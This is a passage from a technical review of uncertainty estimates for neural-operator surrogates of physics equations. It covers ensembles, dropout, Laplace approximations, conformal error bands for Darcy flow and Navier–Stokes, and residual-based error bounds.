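where τ is the factor that makes τσ at least as large as the error at 95% of the test points. If σ is exactly proportional to the error, the score is 0. Scores near 1 or above mean that σ is unrelated to the error. On the heat equation the ensemble scored about 0.05 and the other methods about 0.8. Because τ comes from the test errors themselves, the score would be the same if every σ were ten times smaller, so it says nothing about size.

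Mouli and colleagues attribute the result to differences inside the networks. The ten members had learned quite different weights and produced different intermediate values. On inputs like those in training, the last layer mapped these values to the same correct answer, but training had not forced the members to agree on unfamiliar inputs, so their outputs there differed.

DiverseNO avoids training ten networks by using a single network with several output layers. Its training rewards differences between the weights of those layers, as strongly as possible while keeping the error on familiar inputs within 10% of the best. DiverseNO's n-MeRCI was 2 to 70 times better than that of methods that train only one ordinary network, and comparable to the ensemble's.

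They also corrected each prediction to match the known value of a total that the equations conserve, such as the amount of heat, making the largest changes where σ was largest. With the DiverseNO estimates, the correction reduced the error for small and medium shifts. With the variance-predicting network on the porous-medium equation, where σ was unrelated to the error, it increased the squared error by 1300% at a small shift.

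Later tests support part of this picture. Magnani and colleagues trained FNOs to model a substance that drifts and spreads in a steady flow, then tested them with different physics. The table shows the negative log-likelihood (lower is better), the average of −log p that Swinburne and Perez also use to judge a fit.

| Method | Same physics | Flow reversed at the centre | Reversed flow, heat source and heat sink |
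|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 10 | −5.31 | −3.83 | −1.01 |
| Linearized Laplace | −2.93 | −1.13 | 1.16 |
| Laplace without linearization | −2.58 | 4.40 | 27.05 |
| Random noise added to the input | −2.59 | 2.57 | 494.94 |

For single-step predictions, the ensemble was best in every column, and under the largest shift it gave the true answer about nine times the probability density that linearized Laplace did. When the networks ran on their own output, the ensemble's average prediction was more accurate than a single network's, but its σ did not grow as the errors accumulated.

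The order changed when data were scarce. Magnani and colleagues trained on 25 simulated solutions of Burgers' equation, a simple model of a steepening wave. The mean squared pull was 1.02 for linearized Laplace and 5.60 for the ensemble, whose errors were therefore typically 2.4 times as large as stated. Part of this gap may come from tuning, because they chose the Laplace settings by likelihood on validation data, which amounts to fitting a scale.

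In *Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues (2026) tested five methods on a different kind of network, which stands in for molecular simulations inside a larger flow. An ensemble of six was a strong baseline for recognising unfamiliar flows. A Gaussian process did well after tuning, but they tuned it to separate familiar from unfamiliar data, so it could do worse on a new kind of shift. The Gaussian process also gave a smooth, orderly flow a higher uncertainty than random noise.

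*Structure-preserving variational neural fields* (2026) concludes that approximate Bayesian neural operators still do not reliably detect distribution shift. It recommends separately measuring how far an input lies from the training data, as Sanford and colleagues did with their novelty detector for climate models.

### Disturbing only the lifting layer

Dropout throughout an FNO can remove channels that the network needs, which makes the average prediction worse and the uncertainty bands too wide. Song and colleagues therefore add randomness only to the output of the lifting network, which has 128 of the FNO's 1,196,801 weights. One version switches whole channels off, and the other multiplies them by Gaussian noise. They then scale the bands on held-out data, as they do for the methods they compare against.

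On 100 test cases of Darcy flow, they found the following.

| Method | Coverage | Average half-width of band | Average half-width where the band missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout throughout | 99.0% | 2.34 | 0.93 |
| Laplace | 86.9% | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Ensemble | 99.8% | 1.73 | 1.55 |
| Lifting layer, channels switched off | 99.9% | 2.73 | 1.35 |
| Lifting layer, Gaussian noise | 99.7% | 2.03 | 1.26 |

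On this problem, both versions of Song and colleagues' method gave wider bands than the ensemble at nearly the same coverage, although their paper describes the bands as tighter. Their advantage over the ensemble is that they train in about a tenth of the time. The Laplace bands are hard to judge, because a larger scale factor would have raised both their width and their coverage. The last column shows that every method's bands were narrower than average at the points it missed. The difference was only about 10% for the ensemble, so it was the least likely to give narrow bands where its predictions were wrong.

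The new method, which switches off channels in the lifting layer, was tested on the air flow around 100 cars with unfamiliar shapes. Its error bands contained the true pressure and velocity at 95% of points, compared with 78% for dropout throughout the network, and were slightly narrower on average.

The spread measures sensitivity, as it does for weather models run from perturbed starting states. An error in the remaining million weights therefore affects σ only if it changes that sensitivity.

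### Learning from measured errors

Comparing predictions with the solver's answers is the only way to detect the shared error. *Direct Learning of Calibration-Aware Uncertainty for Neural PDE Surrogates* (Brito, 2026) builds this comparison into training. The method fits most of the network's weights to the training data as usual. Once every five steps, it updates a small set of noise levels using only held-out data. These levels control random disturbances inside the network or at its output. If the network fits the training data better than the held-out data, the noise levels rise to cover the difference.

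Brito tested this with FNOs on simulated one-dimensional equations, hiding part of the data in some runs. The table shows the calibration error, the gap between stated and observed frequencies.

| Share of data visible | Learned noise | Dropout | Ensemble of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.030 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| 60% | 0.002 | 0.037 | 0.049 |
| 80% | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.062 |
| 100% | 0.061 | 0.370 | 0.294 |

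The learned noise was best calibrated in every row, though its advantage over dropout at 80% was negligible. The ensemble had the better likelihood at 60% and 100%, probably because averaging made its predictions more accurate. Rescaling the ensemble and dropout estimates on the same held-out data might have closed much of the gap, but the comparison did not include this. The learned noise grew when less data was visible and shrank with more training examples. In a test on car-surface pressure with only 30 training cars, the uncertainty was highest in the regions with the largest errors. These experiments varied the amount of data but did not test unfamiliar kinds of input.

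*Geometry-Aware Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Operator Learning* (Vendrell-Gallart, Negarandeh and Bostanabad, 2026) leaves the trained network unchanged and fits a Gaussian process to its errors. The Gaussian process measures how similar two points are by comparing their positions, inputs and values inside the network. The method needs an internal value for each point of the shape, which FNOs do not keep because their layers work on Fourier modes, so the tests use another neural operator, Transolver.

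On car-surface pressure, the Gaussian process had a negative log-likelihood of 2.84, compared with 4.16 for an ensemble, 17.21 for dropout and 33.55 for linearized Laplace. The ensemble had a better CRPS, 1.88 against 2.05, and its average prediction was more accurate. Adding the Gaussian process to a trained network took about a tenth of the extra training time the ensemble needed. On airfoils, the Gaussian process's uncertainty was highest around shock waves, where the network's errors were largest.

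To test the methods under distribution shift, Vendrell-Gallart and colleagues sorted the test shapes into four groups by their distance from the training shapes. The Gaussian process's likelihood barely changed between the groups, while linearized Laplace became significantly worse on the more distant ones. All four groups come from the original test set, so this is a milder test than testing on a new type of car.

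### Car bodies and crashes

Tangsali and colleagues did test on new types of car. They trained on fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the tail, and tested on notchbacks and on estates, which have upright tails. The table includes the method described earlier that combines a Gaussian process with a learned residual variance. The last column is the probability that a randomly chosen estate has a higher average σ than a randomly chosen fastback, where 0.5 is chance.

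| Method | Fastback coverage before scaling | Fastback coverage after scaling | Estate coverage after scaling | Rank correlation of σ with error, fastbacks | Telling estates from fastbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 90% | 95% | 91% | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Dropout | 51% | 95% | 93% | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 68% | 95% | 95% | 0.55 | 0.88 |

The ensemble was worst at finding the large errors within a fastback but best at recognising estates. Its scale factors, between 2.6 and 3.4, also transferred best to estates. No method could distinguish notchbacks from fastbacks, with probabilities between 0.45 and 0.56. Conformal prediction can turn this kind of scaling into a coverage guarantee for any neural operator that has an error estimate, but the guarantee does not hold under distribution shift, as *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators* (2026)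 states.

The ensemble's coverage held steady on estates, even though its typical pressure error was 35% larger there than on fastbacks and its average σ for pressure was only 11% larger. Coverage depends only on how many points fall outside their bands, so it changes little if errors already outside the bands grow.

Engineers usually want a single quantity such as drag, which adds up the pressure and friction over the whole surface. If the errors at different points were independent, they would mostly cancel in the sum. But an ensemble member that overestimates pressure at one point tends to overestimate it nearby, so its errors cancel less. Calculating drag separately for each member gave an uncertainty 15 to 22 times larger than assuming independent errors did. For dropout, the factor was only about 1.1.

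Even the larger drag uncertainty did not reliably identify the cars with the largest drag errors. Tangsali and colleagues note that no estimate of this kind can rank errors caused by a bias that all the predictions share. Their accuracy figures suggest such a bias. On estate cars, the drag error was 9.7% for the first ensemble member alone and 9.9% for the average of all five. If the members' errors had been independent and similar in size, averaging would have cut the error by more than half.

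Their crash study shows a similar failure within the range of the training data. The networks predict how a car's structure deforms when engineers change the thickness of 33 parts. After scaling, the bands' coverage at important points inside the car was 98% for dropout and 93% for the Gaussian process, close to the intended 95%. In two of the seven test crashes, where the structure rebounded strongly, the Gaussian process's errors were 3.5 times those in the other five, but its σ was the same. Dropout's errors were 1.8 times as large, but its σ was 17% smaller. Seven crashes are too few to estimate how often this happens.

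### Comparing the studies

The studies agree that the spread of an ensemble or of dropout runs is usually too small before scaling. Their numbers are comparable because the mean squared pull that Magnani and colleagues report is the square of the figure that Tangsali and colleagues use. Ensemble errors were 2.4 times the predicted size for Burgers' equation and 3.1 times for car bodies. Dropout errors were 4.3 times the predicted size for car bodies but only 1.2 times for airfoils, so a scale factor from one problem does not carry over to another.

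The studies also mostly find that σ is larger where the error is larger. Tangsali et al. report correlations, while Song et al., Brito, and Vendrell-Gallart et al. mainly show maps of individual examples, which are weaker evidence. One exception is the Gaussian process in the crash study, whose σ had a correlation of −0.10 with the error when the learned residual part was left out. Under distribution shift, ensembles usually did better than methods that vary a single network's weights, but in every measurement by Tangsali et al. the error grew by a larger factor than σ.

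The evidence on the Laplace approximation conflicts. It was almost perfectly calibrated in Magnani and colleagues' test with scarce data, had too little coverage in Song and colleagues' Darcy test, and had the worst likelihood of the methods in Vendrell-Gallart and colleagues' test on cars. The studies used different networks and set the Laplace scale in different ways, and we cannot tell from their scores which difference matters. Negative log-likelihood depends on the units of the output, so switching pressures from kilopascals to pascals would add 6.9 to every score. It also rewards accurate predictions as well as accurate uncertainties. Mouli and colleagues' n-MeRCI ignores the overall size of the error estimates, and Song and colleagues compare the widths of bands that have different coverage. To tell whether the Laplace estimates have the wrong overall size or are large in the wrong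 places, a study could report the pull and the coverage of a 95% band for each method, before and after fitting one scale factor on the same held-out solver runs.

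## Conformal error bands for Darcy flow and Navier–Stokes

Conformal prediction also fits one scale factor on held-out solver runs, but it adds a rule for choosing the factor and a proof that the bands then reach their stated coverage on average. Greenbury and colleagues used it to widen the bands of generative models, and Kermode used it for force fields.

### The two test problems

Much of the work on conformal bands for neural operators uses two benchmark problems. The first is Darcy flow on a unit square:

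−∇·(a(x)∇u(x)) = 1 inside the square, and u(x) = 0 on its edge

Here a is the permeability of the rock and u is the water pressure. The equation describes a steady flow in which water enters at the same rate everywhere and leaves through the edges.

The other benchmark, which is much harder, uses the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion for a thin, swirling layer with low viscosity. The network receives the vorticity (how fast the fluid is spinning at each point) at time 11 and predicts it at time 21. In *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators*, Stent and Boullé trained a Fourier neural operator whose typical error on this problem was about 13%.

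### From held-out cases to a band

The method is easiest to follow for a surrogate that returns one number, such as the heating demand of an office. The usual version, split conformal prediction, has five steps.

1. Train the surrogate s and an error estimate σ, then freeze both.
2. Run the solver f on n new inputs, called the calibration cases.
3. Score each case by its error divided by its estimated error, rᵢ = |s(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ)| / σ(xᵢ). This is the size of the pull.
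4. For a target coverage of 1 − α, compute (1 − α)(n + 1), round it up to a whole number k, and let λ be the kth smallest score.
5. For each new input x, report the band s(x) ± λσ(x).

With 100 calibration cases and a 90% target, k is 0.9 × 101 = 90.9, rounded up to 91, so λ is the 91st smallest score.

The proof needs the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability distribution. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. Since s and σ do not depend on any of these cases, the n + 1 scores are exchangeable too, and the new score is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. The band contains the true answer when the new score is no larger than λ, which happens when the new score is among the k smallest of all n + 1. Therefore

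P(band contains the truth) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

Ties between scores can only raise this probability. In the example, the probability is 91/101, or 90.1%. The 90th smallest score would give 89.1%, which is why the rule uses n + 1 rather than n. With fewer than nine calibration cases, k is larger than n, and only an infinitely wide band can guarantee 90%.

The surrogate must be frozen before calibration. If it had been trained on the calibration cases, it would fit them unusually well, their scores would be too small, and the score of a new case would tend to rank near the top.

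The 90.1% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets, but a user has only one. Once λ is fixed, the true coverage is the share of all inputs whose score is at most λ. If the scores are independent draws from a continuous distribution, this share follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. For 100 calibration cases that is Beta(91, 10), with a mean of 0.901 and a standard deviation of 0.030. About one user in twenty therefore gets bands that cover less than 85% of inputs. With 1,000 calibration cases, the standard deviation falls to 0.009.

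### One score for a whole field

A neural operator returns a field, so one solved case on an 84 × 84 grid gives 7,056 ratios of error to estimated error. The conformal proof requires one score per case, because the cases are exchangeable and the points within a case generally are not. Errors at neighbouring points are similar, and errors near the edge of a Darcy problem, where the pressure is known to be zero, may be consistently smaller than errors in the middle. Methods handle these ratios differently, so they offer different guarantees.

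| Guarantee at the 90% level | Basis for the scale factor | What the band may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of covered points | All ratios from all cases, pooled | Every point of one solution in ten |
| Every point at once | The largest ratio in each case | Any part of one solution in ten |
| 90% of the domain per solution | The ratio that 90% of the points in a case do not exceed | A tenth of every solution, and any part of one in ten |
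| Total error of the field | The overall error of each case | Where in the field the error lies |

*Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (Chin, 2026) pools the ratios. On heat-conduction problems with a 32 × 32 grid, the bands contained the true temperature at 89.1% of points, against a target of 90%. The correction for sample size should count the 200 calibration fields, because the scores of individual points are not exchangeable. Chin argues that they are, which would give 204,800 calibration scores. One way to count fields is to choose λ so that the bands would miss at most 10% of points across the calibration fields and one new field, even if they missed every point in the new field. This lowers the allowed miss rate on the calibration fields from 10% to 9.55%.

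Covering every point at once is a much older aim in statistics. Lei, Rinaldo and Wasserman (2013), in *A Conformal Prediction Approach to Explore Functional Data*, gave the first simultaneous bands for curves that are valid in finite samples without assuming a distribution for the data. Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini (2021), in *Conformal Prediction Bands for Multivariate Functional Data*, score each case by its largest scaled deviation and prove that the resulting bands contain those calibrated point by point. The extra width can be large. If the errors at 7,056 points were independent and Gaussian, a band would need a half-width of 1.64 standard deviations to cover 90% of points, and 4.33 to cover all of them in 90% of solutions. Real errors vary together, which reduces the gap, but a large error at a single point near a sharp front can widen the band everywhere.

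Guaranteeing coverage of only 90% of the domain makes the band narrower, because it can miss the worst tenth of each solution. But that tenth could be the same sharp front every time. The average share of covered points could also be as low as 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, because one solution in ten may be missed everywhere and the others may be covered at only 90% of their points.

### The uncertainty-quantified neural operator

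Ma, Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar (2024), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification for Operator Learning via Conformal Prediction*, applied the set-fraction guarantee to neural operators. Their uncertainty-quantified neural operator (UQNO) has one network that predicts the solution and another that predicts a high percentile of the first network's error at each point. The second network is trained on separate solved cases with a quantile loss, and a conformal factor then scales its output.

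To make the guarantee hold over the continuous domain and not only at the grid points, Ma and colleagues treat the m grid points as a random sample of the domain. By Hoeffding's inequality, the covered fraction of the sample exceeds the covered fraction of the domain by t or more with probability at most exp(−2mt²). The method therefore requires the band to cover a fraction 1 − γ + t of the grid points, where γ is the fraction of the domain the band may miss, and subtracts exp(−2mt²) from the permitted failure rate α.

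Tests of the method used 5,000 training cases for Darcy flow and only 500 for air pressure over the surfaces of cars. In at least 98% of test cases, the bands had to cover 98% of points for Darcy flow and 96% for cars.

| Method | Darcy: average half-width | Darcy: cases that met the requirement | Cars: average half-width | Cars: cases that met the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.00069 | 99.4% | 0.123 | 18.9% |
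| Laplace | 0.03453 | 100% | 1.947 | 94.6% |
| UQNO | 0.00062 | 98.6% | 0.551 | 98.2% |

UQNO was the only method to meet the target on cars, but Ma and colleagues did not rescale the dropout and Laplace bands on held-out cases. The same conformal step would have brought both to the target. The table is therefore stronger evidence for calibration than for the second network. Maps of individual cases give some evidence that the second network helps. On one car, it predicted large errors along the edges of the front, where the errors were large, and dropout missed part of that region.

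### An exact count on a fixed grid

Stent and Boullé object that the grid points of a standard Fourier neural operator are not a random sample, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to them. The correction is also large on coarse grids. On a 12 × 12 grid with γ = α = 0.1, t must be larger than √(ln 10 / 288) = 0.089, so the band must cover at least 143 of the 144 points.

Their own method drops the guarantee over the continuous domain and counts grid points directly. Each calibration case's score is the 90th percentile of its ratios across the grid points, and the ordinary conformal rule gives λ from these scores. The proof above applies to these scores with no correction for the number of points.

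They compared the two rules on the same pairs of trained networks and the same calibration cases, 500 for Darcy flow and 1,000 for Navier–Stokes.

| Problem and grid | Half-width, exact count | Half-width, Hoeffding correction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darcy, 12 × 12 | 0.00094 | 0.00224 | 2.37 |
| Darcy, 30 × 30 | 0.00055 | 0.00071 | 1.29 |
| Darcy, 84 × 84 | 0.00050 | 0.00059 | 1.16 |
| Navier–Stokes, 16 × 16 | 0.419 | 0.747 | 1.78 |
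| Navier–Stokes, 32 × 32 | 0.354 | 0.472 | 1.33 |
| Navier–Stokes, 64 × 64 | 0.354 | 0.436 | 1.23 |

The narrower bands still met the 90% coverage target. Stent and Boullé reshuffled the calibration and test cases 3,000 times and measured the coverage each time. On the 60 × 60 Darcy grid, the narrower bands' coverage varied around 90% as the Beta distribution predicts, while the corrected bands had about 98% coverage.

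The scale factors λ were between 1.4 and 1.9, so the error network's raw output was too small to give the required coverage. Some of this shortfall is expected, because even a network that correctly predicted the 90th percentile of the error would cover 90% of points only on average. Many individual solutions would have lower coverage, and λ has to be large enough for nine in ten solutions to reach 90%.

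### Moving to a finer grid

A Fourier neural operator can run on a finer grid than the one it trained on, but the conformal guarantee does not carry over. Stent and Boullé applied Darcy networks and bands from each of their coarse grids directly to a 420 × 420 grid. Coverage was zero in every case, with or without the Hoeffding correction meant to allow for this. Interpolating the coarse predictions and bands onto the fine grid worked better, but coverage was near zero for coarse grids up to 42 × 42 and reached the target only from the 84 × 84 grid.

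Aliasing is one reason errors change with the grid. *Fourier Neural Operators Explained* describes how the network's nonlinear steps create waves too short for the grid to represent, which reappear as false longer waves. These false waves depend on the grid spacing, so a network that has learned to work with them on one grid makes new errors on another.

Millard, Lindemann and Baheri (2025), in *Split Conformal Prediction in the Function Space with Neural Operators*, try to predict how errors will change with grid resolution. They score each solved case by its relative total error, weighting each grid point by the area around it so that clusters of points do not count extra. They find the conformal threshold on several grids slightly finer than the training grid, fit a straight line to its logarithm, and extend the line to the resolution they need. This raised coverage on the finer grid from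 87.8% to 90.9% for a one-dimensional Darcy problem, and from 19.9% to only 74.9% for the two-dimensional Poisson equation.

In the Poisson result, the threshold rose by just 11%, from 0.097 to 0.108, yet more than half of the test cases must have had errors between those two values. Nearly every solution was wrong by about the same amount, which suggests that the error comes from the change of grid and hardly depends on the input. When errors are this close together, a small mistake in the extended line changes coverage a lot. Solving a hundred cases on the fine grid and calibrating there would restore the ordinary guarantee, if the solver is fast enough.

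A guarantee for the full continuous solution needs some assumption about what happens between the grid points. Patel and Tewari (2026), in *Distribution-Free Robust Predict-Then-Optimize in Function Spaces*, assume that the solution is smooth. They write it as a sum of waves, calibrate the error on the N longest waves in each direction, and add a margin for the rest:

(total error)² ≤ q + B(a) · N^(−2τ), with probability at least 1 − α

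Here q is the conformal threshold for the squared error, B(a) bounds how rough the solution for input a can be, and τ measures how much less weight the error measure gives to fine detail than the smoothness assumption does. With τ = 1, doubling N cuts the margin to a quarter. For equations such as Poisson's, classical theory gives B(a) from the input alone, up to a constant that the user has to work out for each equation.

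### Poor estimates and uneven coverage

The proof does not require σ to be accurate, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that an uninformative error estimate gives valid but very wide bands. In the invented office example, the errors are 4 MWh for the ordinary 95% and 14 MWh for the glass-fronted 5%. With a constant σ and a target of 98%, the conformal band is ±14 MWh for every office, 3.5 times as wide as the ordinary offices need. If σ correctly reflects the larger errors of glass-fronted offices, the band is ±4 MWh for ordinary offices and ±14 MWh for glass-fronted ones. At a target of 90%, a constant σ gives ±4 MWh for every office, so the band misses every glass-fronted office even though the coverage guarantee holds.

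*A trust layer for fast pedestal-stability surrogates* (Vakhshouri, 2026) reports a similar result for a network that predicts how fast an instability grows at the edge of a hot fusion plasma, using 38,879 solved cases. Conformal bands with one width for all cases had 89.9% coverage overall. Coverage was about 95% for stable plasmas but only 78.4% for the most unstable ones, which would worry an operator most.

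Vakhshouri's remedy was to calibrate separately within ranges of the predicted growth rate. Coverage was then between 88% and 92% in every range, and the bands were about three times as wide for strongly unstable plasmas as for those near the threshold of instability. The ranges have to be based on the predicted rate because the true rate is unknown when the surrogate is used. Each range also needs enough calibration cases.

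### When new inputs differ from the calibration cases

Under distribution shift, the new score is no longer equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores, so the proof fails. Vakhshouri trained and calibrated the network on plasmas with low triangularity (a measure of cross-section shape) and tested it on plasmas with high triangularity. Coverage fell from 90.1% to 85.3%, a smaller drop than Vakhshouri had predicted.

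One remedy is to reweight the calibration cases. If a kind of input is three times as common in use as in calibration, its scores should count three times as much when choosing λ. The new input also gets a weight, and if that weight is more than a fraction α of the total, the band becomes infinite. Suppose α is 10%, 100 calibration cases each have weight 1, and the new input has weight 20 because such inputs are 20 times as common in use. Its share is 20/120, or 17%, so the band is infinite.

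Vakhshouri tested this on a mild shift, where the old and new shapes overlapped. Weighting raised coverage from 89.0% to 91.1% and gave infinite bands for 7.7% of cases. Under the larger shift, 99.7% of the bands were infinite. Infinite bands are correct for inputs unlike any calibration case, but they leave the user without an error estimate.

New solver runs were more useful. Vakhshouri discarded the old calibration cases and recalibrated on a few solved plasmas of the new shape:

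| New solved cases | Average coverage | Half-width of band |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.5% | 0.055 |
| 30 | 90.3% | 0.026 |
| 100 | 90.4% | 0.024 |

For comparison, the half-width was 0.016 on familiar shapes. Thirty cases were enough for a reasonably narrow band, but coverage depended on which thirty. In the worst 5% of draws it was 82% or lower. This is expected, since coverage follows a Beta(28, 3) distribution, which has a mean of 90.3% and a 5th percentile of about 81%. The new cases must also be a random sample. Cases chosen because the network is most uncertain about them are useful for improving the network, but they are not exchangeable with later inputs.

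Vakhshouri also tried sending doubtful plasmas to the original physics code. Two alarms, one based on ensemble disagreement and one on distance from the training data, flagged 22.7% of the plasmas with the new shape, and these would still need the original code. Coverage on the rest was 92.5% with the old calibration. This analysis was an addition to the planned tests.

### Shift over time

Solutions that evolve produce a shift of their own, because the states at a later time come from a different distribution from those at the time of calibration. Millard and colleagues prove that coverage at a later time is at least

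1 − α − d

where d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. If d is 0.05, a 90% band still covers at least 85%.

This bound is often vacuous for whole fields. Stiller, Schneider and Hüllermeier (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Time-Dependent PDEs*, prove that for the heat equation with random initial conditions, d equals its maximum of 1 between any two distinct times, however close. On a grid the distance is smaller but grows quickly with the number of points. In their simple example, every grid point starts with an independent Gaussian value and all values rise at the same constant rate. After a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation, their formula gives a distance of 0.06 for one point, 0.52 for 100 points and 0.97 for 1,000, because averaging over more points makes the rise easier to detect.

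Coverage can fall when the distance is large, but it doesn't have to. It depends only on the scores, and a surrogate that is just as accurate on the drifted fields will have the same scores as before. In a simulation of this case by Stiller and colleagues, however, the coverage of the unweighted methods did drop as the grid became finer. They recommend calibrating only the part of the domain that matters, such as the depths of a lake where certain fish live, even if the surrogate has to predict the whole domain.

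They also tested whether recalibrating regularly solves the problem. Their simulated equations behaved like heat flow run backwards, in which small ripples grow. At each step they calibrated on the latest solved states and predicted the next one, counting a prediction as covered only if the solution lay within the band at every grid point. Coverage stayed at 90% for some settings of the equation but fell below 90% at later steps for others. When errors grow with every step, bands calibrated on the last step are always slightly too narrow for the next. An adaptive method that widens its bands after each miss also fell short, because it needed more steps to adjust.

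Only a weighted method met the coverage target throughout. For linear equations with Gaussian initial conditions, the states stay Gaussian, so Stiller and colleagues could estimate the weights from the mean and covariance of the states at each time. The method met the target partly by producing infinite bands. It was also the only method to reach the target consistently on three sets of laboratory and field measurements, including temperatures in Lake Maggiore. A version that learned the weights with a classifier often covered too little.

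This guarantee does not extend to Navier–Stokes, because the equations are nonlinear and Gaussian states do not stay Gaussian. Millard and colleagues instead used the conformal threshold there as a warning. They calibrated an ensemble of forecasts on a single step, which gave a relative error threshold of 0.023, and then ran the forecast on its own output, so that the surrogate itself caused the shift in its inputs. The error of the ensemble's mean rose from 0.014 at the first step to 0.026 at the sixth, where it passed the threshold.

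Unlike the error, the share of ensemble members within 0.023 of the ensemble mean can be computed without the true solution. This share fell from 98% at the first step to 69% at the fourth and 36% at the fifth, before the error crossed the threshold. Millard and colleagues propose it as a diagnostic, but no theorem connects it to the error. Like any measure of ensemble spread, it misses errors common to all members.

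## Error bounds computed from the equation's residual

When a surrogate replaces the solver of a known equation, the residual, which is what remains when the surrogate's answer is put into the equation, can serve as a warning sign. For many equations, a theorem bounds the error in terms of the residual's size, a proven connection that Millard and colleagues' warning sign lacks. Numerical analysts call this a posteriori error estimation because the estimate is computed from the approximate solution. In *A-posteriori error estimates for the finite element method*, Babuška and Rheinboldt (1978) developed such estimates for a method that builds a solution from simple pieces on a mesh, and proposed them as a basis for programs that refine the mesh automatically.

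These bounds limit the surrogate's distance from the exact solution of the equation, and the reference solver's output also differs slightly from that solution. A surrogate that copied a coarse solver perfectly would have zero surrogate error but a nonzero residual. Bounding the surrogate's difference from the solver therefore requires adding the solver's own error to the bound.

### A resting string and a shaken one

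A stretched string, fixed at both ends, carries a load f(x). (Here f is the load, not the solver's answer.) Its displacement u solves

−u″ = f on (0, 1), with u(0) = u(1) = 0

A surrogate returns s, which is also zero at both ends, and its residual is r = −s″ − f. Since −u″ − f = 0, subtracting shows that the error e = s − u satisfies

−e″ = r

The error is therefore the displacement that the residual would cause if it were a load. To see how large it can be, write both as sums of the waves sin(πx), sin(2πx), sin(3πx) and so on. Differentiating sin(nπx) twice multiplies it by −n²π², so each wave in the error is the matching wave in the residual divided by n²π². The first wave shrinks least, by a factor of π². If ‖g‖ is the root-mean-square size of a function g on the interval, then

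‖e‖ ≤ ‖r‖/π² ≈ 0.10 ‖r‖

The same subtraction works for any linear equation Au = f. The error satisfies Ae = r, so

‖e‖ ≤ C ‖r‖

where the stability constant C is the most by which solving the equation can magnify a load.

Now suppose something shakes the string at almost its natural frequency. The height of the vibration solves −u″ − 9.8u = f, and the divisors change from n²π² to n²π² − 9.8. The divisor for the first wave is 9.87 − 9.80 = 0.07, so C is about 14. A residual of size 0.01 allows an error of up to 0.001 in the resting string and 0.14 in the shaken one.

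The bound has to hold for the worst shape of residual. If the whole residual of 0.01 lies in the first wave, the shaken string's error really is 0.14, but if it lies in the fifth wave, the error is about 0.00004 for either string.

A large residual can also accompany a tiny error. A ripple of 0.001 × sin(100πx) in the surrogate's answer would be invisible on a plot, but differentiating it twice gives a residual with an amplitude of about 99.

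The more likely mismatch depends on how the network is trained. A network trained on solved examples learns to match u, so it keeps errors small in every wave, but its second derivative may be rough and its residual large. A network trained to reduce the residual can keep an error of 0.14 in the shaken string's first wave, because that error adds only 0.01 to the residual.

For the resting string, the simplest finite-element method uses straight pieces and gives the exact displacement at every mesh point. The argument above then applies separately inside each cell. In a cell of width h, the error in the slope is at most h/π times the residual, so smaller cells give a smaller constant. A network's error is not zero at any known set of interior points, so its bound needs the constant for the whole domain. Fanaskov, Rudikov and Oseledets (2024), in *Neural functional a posteriori error estimates*,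 point out more generally that estimates designed for finite elements do not apply to solutions from neural networks.

### Errors that grow with time

A physics-informed neural network takes a position and a time and returns the solution there. Its training reduces the residual at many sampled points, along with the mismatch at the start and the edges, so it needs no solved examples. Hillebrecht and Unger (2022), in *Certified machine learning*, derived an early computable bound for such networks, which also holds for other surrogates. For a linear equation ∂u/∂t = Au, the error obeys ∂e/∂t = Ae + R, where R is the residual. The residual adds new error at every moment, and the equation carries the existing error forward. If the surrogate satisfies the boundary conditions exactly,

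‖e(t)‖ ≤ M e^(ωt) ‖e(0)‖ + ∫₀ᵗ M e^(ω(t−τ)) ‖R(τ)‖ dτ

Here ω is the long-run growth rate of a disturbance, and M, which is at least 1, allows for temporary growth. If the initial error is zero, M = 1 and the residual has a constant size of 0.01, the bound at t = 10 is 0.01 for ω = −1, 0.1 for ω = 0 and 220 for ω = 1.

Hillebrecht and Unger tested the bound on equations with known solutions. For heat in a rod, using the true decay rate, ω ≈ −2, instead of ω = 0 made the bound 2.25 times smaller at the end of the run. For a shape drifting across a square, they trained the network up to t = 4 and ran it to t = 8. The bound still held outside the training range, as it must, and stayed the same order of magnitude as the error.

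Their test on the Klein–Gordon equation, which describes a kind of wave, shows how much the choice of norm matters. When they measured error by a physical energy that includes the slope of the wave, the bound was less than 10% above the true error. When they used displacement and velocity alone, the bound was 10 to 100 times too large. For this second measure, they had estimated M as 164, the largest growth they saw from random starting states. Such a search can only underestimate M. No finite M is large enough, because a ripple with n half-waves that starts at rest soon has a velocity about πn times its initial displacement, and n has no upper limit, so the second bound was not strictly guaranteed.

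They also tried a smooth, decaying Navier–Stokes flow, treating the nonlinear and pressure terms as part of the residual. The estimate was about 100 times the true error, and they note that it is no longer a guaranteed bound.

A proper bound for a nonlinear equation has to account for how the error interacts with the solution. Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026), in *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*, work this out for Burgers' equation, u_t + u u_x = ν u_xx, where the subscripts are derivatives and ν is the viscosity. Subtracting the equation for u from the one for the prediction v leaves terms in which the error multiplies v and its slope. Multiplying by e and integrating over space then gives

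d‖e‖/dt ≤ γ(t) ‖e‖ + ‖r‖

The growth rate γ is at most half the steepest downward slope of v, minus the damping from viscosity. Errors can therefore grow where fast fluid runs into slower fluid. The rate depends only on the prediction, so the user can compute it without the true solution.

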